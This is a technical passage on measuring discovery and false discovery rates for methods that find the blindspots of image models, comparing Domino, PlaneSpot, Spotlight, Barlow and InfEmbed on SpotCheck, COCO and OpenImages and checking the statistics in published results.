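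Slice Finder (conference version 2019) describes slices by combinations of column values, such as "country = Germany and gender = male", and treats each slice as a statistical hypothesis. It compares the model's average loss inside and outside the slice with Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal sizes and variances. It also requires the difference to be large relative to the spread of the losses, because even a trivial difference is statistically significant in a very large slice. The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. Chung and colleagues calculate that eight tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one, and a search may test thousands of slices.

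Slice Finder uses alpha-investing, from Foster and Stine's *Alpha-Investing*, because Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure needs the number of tests in advance and a user may decide at any point to continue the search. In alpha-investing, the search starts with a small budget of permitted error. Each test draws on this budget, and each rejected null hypothesis adds to it. Slice Finder uses the entire budget on every test because it assumes that most real problems turn up early. It therefore tests the simplest descriptions first and, among those, the largest slices.

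Alpha-investing controls the marginal false discovery rate, which divides the expected number of mistakes by the expected number of rejections, E(V)/E(R). Foster and Stine describe this as a weaker criterion, and the difference can be large. Suppose that a search returns a single false slice half the time and 99 correct slices the other half. The marginal rate is 0.5/50, or 1%, but the ordinary false discovery rate is 50%, because half of all users receive a list with nothing true in it. (The formula in Chung and colleagues also needs a small correction. If the model has no bad slices, every rejection is a mistake and the ratio is 1, whatever the procedure. The version that alpha-investing actually controls adds a constant to the denominator.)

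The guarantee may not hold exactly for Slice Finder, because it discards slices with small differences before testing and then tests the rest on the same data. This favours slices that look bad by accident, particularly small ones. Chung and colleagues compared alpha-investing with the two older procedures on census data and preferred it, mainly because it suits interactive use. Their account of the error rates is hard to follow, since they call Bonferroni conservative and in the same sentence say it has a high false discovery rate. In the experiments with planted slices, they assumed that every slice was significant, so those scores do not show how much accuracy would be lost by controlling false discoveries.

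Madras and colleagues test each hypothesis on data separate from the data that suggested it. They study language models and image generators, where a discovery is a pattern such as "the model draws orange cats less than 40% of the time when asked for a cat in a kitchen". Existing search methods driven by language models had false discovery rates of 0.4 to 0.95. When the researchers used half of each method's queries to propose patterns and the other half to test them, the rate fell to around the target of 0.1, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average.

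Part of that loss comes from allowing the tests to depend on one another, as they do when patterns overlap. Madras and colleagues convert each p-value into an e-value, a number that is at most 1 on average if the null hypothesis is true and grows with the evidence against it. One conversion is E = κp^(κ−1), with κ fixed in advance between 0 and 1. With K candidates and a false discovery rate limit of α, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least K/(kα), and accepts the top k candidates. For five candidates, α = 0.1 and κ = 0.5, a lone discovery needs an e-value of at least 50, or a p-value of at most 0.0001, whereas Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure would accept a p-value of 0.02. The experiments used a boosted version that is less strict. DISCO, the method the paper introduces, recovers some of the lost discoveries because it does not require the number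 of candidates in advance.

One could add the same step to slice discovery by forming groups on half of the test images and testing them on the other half. This would catch groups that looked bad only by chance, but it would not reproduce SpotCheck's results, because it checks only whether the model does worse on a group. H3 would pass easily, since the model fails on nearly all of its images, although SpotCheck counts it as false at a threshold of 0.8. H5 would also pass if the model did badly on those 30 photographs for a reason unrelated to any planted blindspot.

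## Counting false discoveries when the model may have other failures

Calculating the false discovery rate accurately requires a complete list of the model's blindspots. For a model trained on photographs, experimenters know only the blindspots they planted. The model almost certainly has others, and if a slice-discovery method finds one of them, the finding wrongly counts as a false discovery.

This can reverse a comparison. Both invented methods below searched the same model, which has planted blindspots and some natural ones.

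| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that match a planted blindspot | 4 | 4 |
| Groups that show an unplanted failure | 3 | 0 |
| Groups that show no failure | 3 | 4 |
| False discovery rate, planted list only | 6/10 = 0.60 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| False discovery rate, complete list | 3/10 = 0.30 | 4/8 = 0.50 |

Method B looks better against the planted list, but half of method A's apparent false discoveries were real weaknesses. An incomplete list can only raise the measured false discovery rate, so the measured rate is an upper limit on the true one. A score of 0.05 is therefore a good result, but a method that scored 0.60 could have a true rate anywhere from 0 to 0.60. This is why Plumb and colleagues reported no false discovery rate for COCO.

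They also considered it unrealistic to complete the list by checking every coherent group of photographs. Their informal look at ordinary models suggests that the list would be long. A colleague, asked to name any ImageNet class, chose "library". Using a two-dimensional plot of the model's embeddings, they soon found that the model was less confident on libraries seen from outside and on single bookshelves. When they checked a known weakness on blond men, they found another on blond women playing sports. For tench and tiger cats, the plot also showed groups of mislabelled photographs. A method that returned such a group would have found a fault in the data, which is useful to know about but isn't a failure of the model.

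*HiBug2* states that error slices have no ground truth, because people may define and label the attributes of the same images very differently. This claim seems too strong for planted blindspots, since the experimenter defined them, but it is fair for natural ones.

Some tests avoid the problem by ignoring surplus groups. Konforti and colleagues score each known slice using only the returned group that best matches it. They let Domino and Spotlight return 2 to 20 groups on datasets with 2 known slices, so up to 18 groups could go unscored.

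### Making the list complete

For SpotCheck's drawings, the known blindspots are close to a complete list of the model's failures. The model also gets 1% of the images outside those blindspots wrong, and these errors could include a small failure that isn't on the list.

Even then, the list does not include every group on which the model does badly, although every such group overlaps a blindspot on the list. If a model's only blindspot is defined by five attribute values, dropping one value from the description gives a group twice as large. Half of this group lies in the blindspot, so the model gets about 50% of it right, compared with 99% elsewhere. By the formal definition, the broader group is also a blindspot, but at a precision threshold of 0.8 it counts as a false discovery. This is reasonable, because half of its images lie outside the original blindspot.

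The simulated predictions of Eyuboglu and colleagues also complete the list, and they work with real photographs. For each image, the program draws a predicted probability from one of four beta distributions (adjustable distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1), depending on the image's true label and whether it is in the slice. For natural images, the predictions were correct 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% outside. For chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, the outside rate was 80%. The errors outside the slice are random, so no other kind of image is harder than the rest.

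They did this to make missed slices easier to interpret, since a method that misses the intended slice in a trained model may have found a different real failure. They did not use the complete list to count false discoveries, because they, too, score only the best match for each slice. Anyone who reruns the simulated cases could compute the false discovery rate.

The scattered errors make the task harder in one way, because a slice with 5% of the natural images contains only about 11% of the simulated errors, while a SpotCheck blindspot of the same size would contain about 84% of the model's errors. The model also does worse than average on groups that partly overlap the slice. If 30% of a group's images come from the slice, the expected accuracy on that group is 64.5%, compared with 75% outside the slice.

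The main drawback of a simulated model is that it has no embeddings to search. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore ran Spotlight on embeddings from models trained on images and text together, so their results apply to how Spotlight forms groups but not to the original method as a whole.

Simulation can also change which method looks best. With simulated predictions on natural images, Domino's clustering did nine percentage points better using CLIP embeddings than using embeddings from BiT, a network trained on images alone, but there was no difference with trained models. Scores were often higher in simulation, which Eyuboglu and colleagues attribute partly to unlabelled failures in the trained models and partly to smaller drops in accuracy on the intended slices. A false discovery rate from simulated predictions would be well defined, but it might therefore not carry over to trained models.

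### Testing a group on new images

Even without a complete list, an experimenter can check whether each returned group reflects a real weakness. The returned images are poor evidence of this, as the earlier example of zebras with people showed. Suppose the test set has 200 photographs of zebras with people and the model gets 180 right. The table shows how the model's apparent accuracy depends on which of these photographs a method returns.

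| Photographs returned | Accuracy on them | Expected accuracy on new photographs of zebras with people |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 errors | 0% | 90% |
| The 20 errors and 40 others | 67% | 90% |
| All 200 | 90% | 90% |

The middle row is more dangerous in practice than the top one because 67% accuracy looks like a believable weakness, while 0% should make anybody suspicious. If the model is right on 90% of everything else, the 67% group would even pass a check that requires a 20-point gap in accuracy.

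Some groups will look weak by chance, even if a method forms them without looking at errors. With 25 groups of 40 images each and a true accuracy of 90% in every group, the chance that at least one has a measured accuracy of 80% or less is about 66%. Measuring accuracy on new images removes both this effect and the bias from using errors to form the groups. Two procedures from 2026 described earlier, JANUS and the e-value tests of Madras and colleagues, include a check on unused data in the search itself.

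Plumb and colleagues propose a two-step test. First, a person looks at a group of images and describes in words where the model fails. The experimenter then gathers new images that fit the description, without knowing how the model does on them, and measures its performance. A group with no common theme should fail the first step because nobody can describe it. The test also works for tools that do not return groups of images, such as programs that explain individual predictions.

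They tried this on the tench described earlier, with pictures from Google Images. Their hypothesis was that tench are harder to recognize in underwater pictures than in pictures of fish in nets or in people's hands. The model recognized the fish in 79 of 80 pictures with nets or hands and in 35 of 40 underwater pictures, a difference with a p-value of about 0.015 (Fisher's exact test). The difference between nets and water alone could easily be chance. The weakness is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A 95% interval for recognition under water runs from 74% to 95%, so the gap could be as small as four points or as large as 25. The measured gap of 11 points would pass the check in the Domino paper but not the one for COCO.

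### Whether people describe real failures

Johnson and colleagues ran the two-step test with 15 computer science students. They trained a model to detect objects in COCO photographs and planted no failures. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took the top four groups from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot, 40 groups in all. For comparison, they added 20 sets of randomly chosen errors.

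The participants did not know where a group came from. They saw 20 of its images with the model's errors marked, wrote one description of where the model does badly, and selected the images that matched it. Each person described 12 groups and three people described each group, which produced 180 descriptions.

To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to rank the test photographs of that object by how well they fitted it. They went through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that actually matched. The description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 points lower than on the 100 photographs closest to the phrase "a photo of" followed by the object's name. They left out 44 descriptions with fewer than 15 matching photographs.

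| Source of the groups | Correct descriptions | Share correct | Range if the excluded descriptions were all wrong or all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 18 of 51 | 35% | 30% to 45% |
| PlaneSpot | 20 of 41 | 49% | 33% to 65% |
| Domino | 32 of 44 | 73% | 53% to 80% |

(The counts are those that fit the published percentages and standard errors. The appendix gives slightly different totals. The last column is this text's calculation.)

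Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant (p = 0.0007), and the last column shows that the excluded descriptions cannot have reversed it. PlaneSpot's advantage was not significant. The p-values are probably somewhat too small, because the test treats the descriptions as independent even though each participant wrote up to 12 of them.

About a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino's groups and half of those based on PlaneSpot's did not identify a failure of the required size. These are the false discoveries in this setting, and counting them did not require a list of true blindspots. But a third of the descriptions based on random errors were also correct, so some of the methods' successes may have come from participants guessing well about what makes an object hard to see.

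The shares also depend heavily on how the researchers found the matching photographs. CLIP tends to rank typical, unobstructed views higher. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked highest for it, but in 58% of all broccoli photographs. In the main analysis, Johnson and colleagues allowed for this by using CLIP to choose both samples. They also tried two alternatives.

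| Source of the groups | Main analysis | Comparison with all photographs of the object | Contrastive search, same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All descriptions | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The contrastive search ranks photographs by how much better they fit the description than the plain name of the object. In a small trial with five descriptions, 75% of the photographs it found matched the description, compared with 48% for the ordinary search. But the matching photographs it found were also harder for the model, whose accuracy was 30% on them and 47% on those from the ordinary search. So a sample of new images can misrepresent a group, just as the returned images can.

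Domino did better than PlaneSpot, and PlaneSpot did better than random errors, in all three analyses and at every required gap up to 50 points. The study is therefore better evidence for how the methods rank than for how often each misleads people.

It also gives a reason to doubt that a group has one correct description. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. Two agreed for 45% of the groups, and all three differed for the remaining 30%. The real disagreement may be greater, since two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so.

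The instructions may have caused some of the disagreement. In a pilot study with free-form answers, participants often combined two ideas, such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes with a striped animal. In the main study, participants had to choose one idea, so two people who saw the same two patterns could choose differently. Whether a group counts as a true or false discovery can therefore depend on who interprets it.

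### Finding every example that fits

A more thorough check would use every example that fits a description, and language models have made this affordable, at least for text. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduced SemSlicer, a program that turns a description into a yes-or-no question and has a language model answer it for each text in a dataset. A stronger model can first label a few examples to guide the model that labels the rest. Simple word searches miss many more of the matching texts. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for "location" found only 6% of the texts about location.

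Yang and colleagues tested this on 26 slices that already had labels, from four datasets for tasks such as detecting hate speech. According to those labels, the tested models were significantly less accurate on seven of the slices. Using SemSlicer's labels instead gave the same seven slices and one false alarm. Labelling 6,000 texts for one slice cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for paid annotators. The language models they used are now old, so accuracy and cost have probably both improved.

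The false alarm came from the slice of texts about gay people in a hate-speech test. The tested model was right on 70.6% of the slice, slightly better than its 69.4% on the whole dataset, but on only 63.8% of the texts that SemSlicer selected. Selecting the wrong texts can therefore make a model seem weak on a slice when it isn't. But when the researchers reread 40 texts that SemSlicer seemed to have put in a slice wrongly, they judged that 24 belonged there and that the human annotators had missed them.

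The result also depends on what counts as a failure. Accuracy on the seven weak slices was between 6 and 22 points below accuracy on the whole dataset, and only one slice was at least 20 points below. Reviews that mentioned the hotel pool had a gap of 16 points, but there were only about 12 of them and the gap was not significant. A significance test misses large gaps in small slices and also picks out small gaps when the slice is large, so an experimenter should also set a minimum gap.

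Yang and colleagues took their slices from existing labels, not from descriptions that people wrote after looking at a method's groups, so their experiment tests only the checking step. They see slice discovery and SemSlicer as complementary, with the first used to find where a model might fail and the second to test whether it does.

### Reporting a range for photographs

An experimenter could estimate a false discovery rate for photographs by combining planted blindspots with checks on new images, though this is a suggestion and not published practice. The experimenter would first match the returned groups to the planted blindspots, then have people describe the remaining groups and test each description on new images. If four of ten groups matched a planted blindspot, three others proved to be real failures, two did not and one remained undecided, the false discovery rate would be between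 0.2 and 0.3. Counting every group that didn't match a planted blindspot as false would give 0.6.

The number of undecided groups depends on how many new images the experimenter can find. Suppose the model is right on 90% of other photographs and on 60% of the new ones that fit a description. With 40 new images, the 95% interval for the gap in accuracy runs from about 16 to 45 points, so the group is undecided if a real failure requires a gap of at least 20 points. With 100 images, the interval runs from 21 to 40 points, and the group counts as a real failure.

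## What the tests found and how to read the numbers

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) ran Barlow, Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot on 100 SpotCheck models, and then on models with planted blindspots in photographs from COCO and OpenImages. The table gives each method's average over the models, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error indicates how far the average would typically move if one repeated the experiment with other models of the same kind.

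| | SpotCheck, discovery rate | SpotCheck, false discovery rate | COCO, discovery rate | OpenImages, discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 (0.04) | 0.03 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.03) | 0.39 (0.05) |
| Spotlight | 0.79 (0.03) | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.14 (0.04) | 0.56 (0.04) |
| Domino | 0.64 (0.04) | 0.07 (0.01) | 0.38 (0.05) | 0.57 (0.05) |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.02 (0.01) | 0.48 (0.05) | 0.61 (0.05) |
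| Precision threshold | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recall threshold | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Models | 100 | Up to 100 | 65 | 48 or 49 |

PlaneSpot has the best figure for both rates on the drawings. Its lead over Spotlight in discovery rate is about twice the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real. Its lead over Barlow in false discovery rate is only 0.01 and could easily be due to chance. Barlow's rate of 0.03 is also less impressive than it looks, because it leaves out the many models in which Barlow covered no blindspot.

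### Why the levels differ

PlaneSpot's detection rates of 88% for drawings (SpotCheck), 48% for everyday photographs (COCO) and 61% for pictures of birds (OpenImages) are not directly comparable, because each test uses different thresholds for counting a discovery. For example, a group of photographs that is 60% swans and contains 40% of all the swans would count as a discovery under the OpenImages thresholds, but it would miss COCO's recall threshold and both of SpotCheck's thresholds.

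The models also differ. A SpotCheck model gets nearly every image in its blindspots wrong, while a COCO model's recall only has to be 20 points lower there, so the errors a method looks for are much sparser. COCO models probably have natural failures too, which can take up places in a method's list. About half the COCO blindspots are narrow ones such as "elephants with people", whereas every OpenImages blindspot is a whole kind of bird, so the higher scores on OpenImages are not evidence that birds are an easier subject.

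Failures in photographs can also be hard to cluster because of how they are arranged in the embedding. Plumb and colleagues plotted the embeddings of ordinary models and looked at weaknesses that nobody had planted. Photographs of frisbees without dogs or people were scattered as outliers instead of forming a proper cluster. The model's confidence declined gradually towards the region containing photographs of baseball gloves with people but away from a baseball field. The surrounding photographs, nearly all taken on baseball fields, also had low confidence, so a clustering program would have no clear boundary to find.

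All four methods scored lower on COCO than on SpotCheck, even though the COCO thresholds were more lenient. A high score on SpotCheck's drawings is therefore a poor predictor of the score on COCO's photographs, and Plumb and colleagues warn against using it as one.

### How much of the ranking carries over

PlaneSpot comes first and Barlow last in all three tests, while Spotlight and Domino change places. On COCO, Domino leads Spotlight by 0.24, nearly four times the standard error of the difference. PlaneSpot's lead over Domino there is 0.10, or about 1.4 standard errors. On OpenImages the top three methods lie within 0.05 of one another, and another sample of models could well put them in a different order. (All the methods searched the same models, so a comparison model by model would be more sensitive than these rough calculations.)

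The same researchers ran all three tests, trained the same type of network each time and planted every blindspot by assigning wrong labels. On the Domino paper's test cases, where most of the failures have causes other than wrong labels, Yu and colleagues found PlaneSpot the weakest of four methods.

Plumb and colleagues suspected that Domino's low rank on SpotCheck was related to its use of CLIP embeddings. CLIP was trained on photographs and captions from the web, and such photographs look little like SpotCheck's drawings of striped squares. The researchers therefore replaced the CLIP embeddings with those of the tested model, which Spotlight uses, and kept Domino's clustering method.

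| Method on SpotCheck | Embedding | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | CLIP | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Domino, modified | Tested model | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Spotlight | Tested model | 0.79 | 0.09 |

With the new embedding, Domino found as many blindspots as Spotlight and made fewer false discoveries. Its original score on SpotCheck therefore reflects the choice of embedding at least as much as the clustering, and the main table doesn't measure the quality of Domino's mixture model on its own.

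The experiment doesn't show that the tested model's embedding is better in general, because mislabelled blindspots give it an advantage it may lack for natural failures. Plumb and colleagues attribute Domino's lead over Spotlight on COCO to CLIP representing photographs well. That explanation is plausible but untested, because they report the embedding swap only for drawings.

They also tested which parts of PlaneSpot matter, using 50 other SpotCheck models. Its discovery rate was 0.85 or 0.86 with two or four dimensions, 0.66 with eight and 0.53 with sixteen. PlaneSpot reduces the dimensions with a program called scvis. Replacing scvis with principal component analysis, which can only project the data onto a flat plane, gave a rate of 0.70 with two dimensions. The common plotting method t-SNE, which can bend and stretch the data to keep similar images together, did as well as scvis. The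 pattern was the same on COCO, where scvis and t-SNE scored 0.48 and principal component analysis scored 0.33. So PlaneSpot's strength seems to come from clustering in very few dimensions after a flexible reduction, and scvis itself is replaceable.

### What makes blindspots harder to find

Every method did worse on SpotCheck as the number of blindspots in a model rose from one to three. Discovery rates fell and false discovery rates rose. The fall in the discovery rate isn't built into the formula, because the rate is a share. A method that found each blindspot 80% of the time, whatever else the model got wrong, would score 0.80 with one, two or three. (The rise in the false discovery rate is weaker evidence, since SpotCheck counts further down the list when there is more to find.)

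The COCO models with only broad blindspots showed a similar decline. Domino had the higher discovery rate when these models had one blindspot, and PlaneSpot did when they had two or three. The two methods were about equal on models with a single narrow blindspot. Domino would have ranked first if every model in the main COCO experiment had had one broad blindspot, but 39 of the 65 had more than one blindspot, which helped PlaneSpot lead overall.

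A missed blindspot can also do the most damage in a model that has several. Plumb and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2022), who found that repairing a single blindspot often makes the model worse on others. A developer who knows about only one of three blindspots may repair it and unknowingly make the other two worse.

Narrow blindspots were harder to find than broad ones for every method on COCO. On SpotCheck, where narrow blindspots are also rarer, this was true for every method except Spotlight.

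Detection also depended on which features defined the blindspot. All four methods were less likely to find a blindspot if its definition specified whether the square was above or below the middle of the picture. Texture and the presence of a circle also made a difference, mainly to Barlow and Domino, which take their embeddings from outside networks. PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the tested model's own embeddings, were less sensitive. The wrong labels probably explain this difference too, since nothing in an outside network's training required it to represent the height of a square. PlaneSpot and Spotlight may therefore look more robust here than they would with natural failures.

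### Tuning with the answers known

Each method has settings that the user must choose. Plumb and colleagues varied each method's main setting on 20 separate SpotCheck models, then ran the main experiment with the settings that worked best.

| Method | Setting | Values tried | Lowest discovery rate | Highest discovery rate | Main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | Greatest depth of the decision tree | 3 to 12 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
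| Spotlight | Minimum total weight in the ball | 0.005 to 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Domino | Weight of labels and predictions | 5 to 20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| PlaneSpot | Weight of the model's confidence | 0 to 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Settings affected the scores as much as the choice of method did. PlaneSpot scored 0.57 when its clustering left out the model's confidence, well below a tuned Domino. Comparing one method at its best setting with another at an arbitrary one would therefore be a poor test of either.

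All four methods scored between 0.05 and 0.09 lower in the main experiment than in tuning. When several settings are compared on 20 models, the best score is partly luck, and those 20 models may have been a little easier than the rest. Scores on the tuning models are therefore too high, which is a reason to test on a separate set of models, as Plumb and colleagues did.

Spotlight's average discovery rate can obscure differences between settings. The average was 0.49 with a minimum weight of 0.005 and 0.88 with both 0.01 and 0.02, but the last two settings differed considerably in how well they found blindspots defined by five, six and seven features.

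A rough calculation suggests why. The methods searched only images with squares, and a blindspot whose definition includes the square contains one in 16, 32 or 64 of those images, depending on whether it has five, six or seven features. The smallest blindspots therefore hold about 1.56% of the images. No image in Spotlight's ball has a weight above 1, so a ball with a total weight of 2% of the data must contain at least 2% of the images. Even if it contained all of a seven-feature blindspot, its precision would be at most 1.56/2, or about 0.78, just under the threshold of 0.8. A minimum of 4% rules out the six-feature blindspots in the same way, and the discovery rate at that setting was 0.48. At the other extreme, ten balls of 0.5% together hold about 5% of the images, barely enough to cover four fifths of a single five-feature blindspot.

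If this is right, each minimum weight suits blindspots of a certain size. Plumb and colleagues conclude that a model with blindspots of different sizes may have no single best minimum weight.

Plumb and colleagues could tune the methods only because they knew the blindspots. A developer with an ordinary model can't calculate a discovery rate, and so can't tell that Spotlight has a rate of 0.49 when it could reach 0.88. The published SpotCheck scores are best read as what each method can achieve when someone has already found good settings on similar problems. The same difficulty affects the COCO scores, because Plumb and colleagues could not tune the methods for each model there and think their settings were probably not the best. A developer could run a method at several settings and read all the groups, but that would mean more reading and more false discoveries.

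### Where the missed blindspots went

To find out why the methods fail on SpotCheck, Plumb and colleagues sorted the images from the blindspots each method missed into their four categories. "Merged" images are in groups that mix several blindspots, and "impure" images are in groups with too many images from outside all the blindspots.

| Method | Blindspots missed (1 minus discovery rate) | Not returned | Found | Merged | Impure |
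|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Spotlight | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Domino | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

(The last four columns should add up to 1. Spotlight's come to 0.96, a larger shortfall than rounding allows.)

The large share of merged images in every row helps explain why discovery rates fall as the number of blindspots rises, since merging can happen only when a model has more than one blindspot.

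The shares of merged images describe only the blindspots that a method missed. PlaneSpot has the highest share, but it missed few blindspots. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough idea of how much merging affects each method overall: about 0.07 for PlaneSpot and Spotlight, 0.13 for Domino and 0.22 for Barlow. PlaneSpot's row is also based on little data, because with a discovery rate of 0.88 it can have missed a blindspot in only 12 to 36 of the 100 models.

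The "found" column shows how close the misses were. When Spotlight missed a blindspot, the groups that belonged to it contained 46% of its images on average, so many of these misses would count as discoveries at the recall threshold of 0.3 that Plumb and colleagues used for OpenImages. PlaneSpot had no near misses of this kind. A lower recall threshold could therefore let Spotlight match or pass PlaneSpot, while a lower precision threshold would probably favour PlaneSpot, since some of its merged groups would then count. The order of the top two methods on SpotCheck may depend on the choice of 0.8 as the threshold.

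Blindspots may be merged because the embedding places them in the same spot or because the clustering fails to separate them. Plumb and colleagues looked at PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps for the ten models in which merging had hurt it most. In eight of them, they could easily see the true blindspots as separate areas, so they concluded that the methods caused the merging, not the embeddings. That is convincing for PlaneSpot, although people see the borders more readily when they know where the blindspots are. For the other three methods it is only suggestive, because Barlow and Domino search different embeddings and none of the three uses PlaneSpot's map.

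In the remaining columns, Spotlight is the only method that leaves a sizeable share of the images out of its groups, and Plumb and colleagues suggest that methods should divide up the whole dataset instead. Barlow is the only one that loses more to impure groups than to merged ones. Plumb and colleagues take this and its low scores as a sign that decision trees that split on one feature at a time are not a promising way to form groups.

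### Reading a claim: InfEmbed on SpotCheck

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested their influence-based method, InfEmbed, on a version of SpotCheck. They report these figures and conclude that InfEmbed improves on PlaneSpot.

| | Barlow | Spotlight | Domino | PlaneSpot | InfEmbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate | 0.43 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.03) | 0.64 (0.04) | 0.85 (0.03) | 0.91 (0.09) |
| False discovery rate | 0.03 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.55) | 0.07 (0.01) | 0.07 (0.01) | 0.15 (0.62) |

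InfEmbed has the highest discovery rate, but also the highest false discovery rate, about twice PlaneSpot's. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed blindspot is compared with a wasted investigation, and Wang and colleagues don't discuss this tradeoff. When they tried two other clustering programs with the same embeddings, they reported only the discovery rates, 0.92 and 0.89, as evidence that performance had held up.

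The error of 0.62 can't be right. For shares between 0 and 1, the standard error of an average over n models is at most 0.5/√(n − 1), so it never exceeds 0.5, even with two models. The figure can't be the standard deviation across models either, because shares that average 0.15 have a standard deviation of at most about 0.4. The 0.62 may be a misprint for 0.062. Spotlight's 0.55 is also impossible, and the corresponding figure in the SpotCheck paper is 0.01.

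InfEmbed's average discovery rate of 0.91 can have a standard error of 0.09 only if the average covers at most 12 models. If that error is correct, InfEmbed's lead of 0.06 over PlaneSpot is smaller than the uncertainty in the lead, and chance could easily have produced it.

The methods' scores also seem to come from different tests. The averages for Barlow, Spotlight and Domino match the SpotCheck paper's to the last digit, so Wang and colleagues probably copied them from there. Those scores come from 100 models with six to eight free attributes, whereas Wang and colleagues tested InfEmbed on a replica with four. Most of the original blindspots are defined by more than four attributes, so the replica's blindspots must have been generally broader, and all the methods except Spotlight detected broad blindspots more easily.

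PlaneSpot's figures are harder to trace, since the SpotCheck paper now gives 0.88 and 0.02. PlaneSpot's figures probably do not come from the run that produced InfEmbed's. If no model has more than three blindspots, an average discovery rate of 0.85 with a standard error of 0.03 requires more than 20 models, while InfEmbed's standard error allows at most 12. An earlier version of SpotCheck is a likelier source. *Evaluating Systemic Error Detection Methods Using Synthetic Images* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) presented the framework at a workshop, and Wang and colleagues cite a preprint with that title. The workshop paper's abstract describes PlaneSpot only as "competitive with existing methods" and gives no rates, so this is a guess. The false discovery rate could also be a copying error, because 0.07 (0.01) is the entry for Domino, directly before PlaneSpot in the table.

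The conclusion depends on which version is used. Compared with the current figures, InfEmbed's discovery rate is 0.03 higher, but its false discovery rate is more than seven times as high. These results don't show that InfEmbed is a poor method, and it did well against Domino on other test cases. But its SpotCheck result shows only that it found most of the blindspots in a small, simplified version of the test.

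### The pair in recent work

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 appear to report a discovery rate together with a false discovery rate. *GH-ESD* reports the precision of the top-ranked images in a group, as do Konforti and colleagues. Yu and colleagues also report it, but their main score is their own measure of coherence.

The closest recent use is by Madras and colleagues, who search generative models for patterns of behaviour. Before turning to real models, they tested their method, DISCO, on an artificial problem with known answers. Each "behaviour" was a small region of a mathematical space where trials succeed more often than at a fixed background rate. In each round, a search method picks a point and runs 30 trials there. It reports the points where success seems more frequent than the background rate. Coverage is the share of regions in which the method reported at least one point. This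 is more lenient than SpotCheck's discovery rate because one point is enough, with no recall threshold.

The researchers set limits on the false discovery rate of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. DISCO and a simpler related method stayed within all four, and DISCO had better coverage. A third method, which accepted each point based only on the strength of the evidence for that point, had the highest coverage, but its false discovery rate exceeded the limits. Coverage was low for every method because the researchers had deliberately spread the behaviours thinly.

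Real models have no list of behaviours to check against, so coverage can't be calculated. Madras and colleagues instead tested each reported pattern on 100 new queries and counted the patterns that held up. They used the same tests to estimate the false discovery rate in two ways. The simple way counts a pattern as false if its p-value is above 0.05, which wrongly rejects real but small effects. Their main estimate relies on p-values being spread evenly between 0 and 1 when there is no effect, so the number of large p-values indicates how many patterns are false. The two estimates sometimes differed on individual tasks but were mostly similar on average. A count of confirmed patterns can rank methods that had the same number of queries, but it doesn't show how many patterns all of them missed.

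### Checks for a reported pair of rates

1. Look at both rates for every method and every variant. A higher discovery rate with a higher false discovery rate is an exchange, and its value depends on what the groups are for.
2. Find the precision and recall thresholds, the number of groups each method could return and the part of the list that the false discovery rate covers. If any of these differ between two papers, their scores are not comparable.
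3. Count the models behind each average, including those left out of the false discovery rate because the method found nothing.
4. Check that every method searched the same models. Scores that match an earlier paper to the last digit are probably copies, and the test may have changed since.
5. See whether the printed errors are possible, and whether the lead is larger than they are.
6. Note how many blindspots each model had and how broad they were, since either can change the winner.
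7. Find out who chose the settings and on which data. Scores from the models used for tuning will be too high, and a rival method at its default setting may be far below its best.

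## Other scoring rules and tests beyond image classification

The most common alternative to the two rates is precision-at-10, which Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in the Domino paper. It needs no thresholds. For each returned group, the experimenter takes the ten images that the method ranks as most likely to belong to it and counts how many lie in the true slice. Each true slice gets the score of its best-matching group, and the final score is the average over the true slices. In the notation used for the two rates, with H⁽¹⁰⁾ for the top ten images of group H,

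precision-at-10 = (1/M) Σₘ maxₖ |Hₖ⁽¹⁰⁾ ∩ Tₘ| / 10.

The score suits how people use these methods, since a developer usually looks at a handful of images from each group. But for each slice, it uses only ten images from one group. The table shows three hypothetical methods searching for a true slice of 1,000 images.

| What the method returns | Precision-at-10 | Recall | False groups |
|---|---|---|---|
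| One group of 10 images, all from the slice | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0 of 1 |
| The same group and 19 unrelated ones | 1.0 | 0.01 | 19 of 20 |
| One group of 1,000 images, 900 from the slice, including 9 of the top 10 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 of 1 |

The third method has the lowest score even though it found almost the whole slice. The second method returned 19 useless groups, which did not lower its score.

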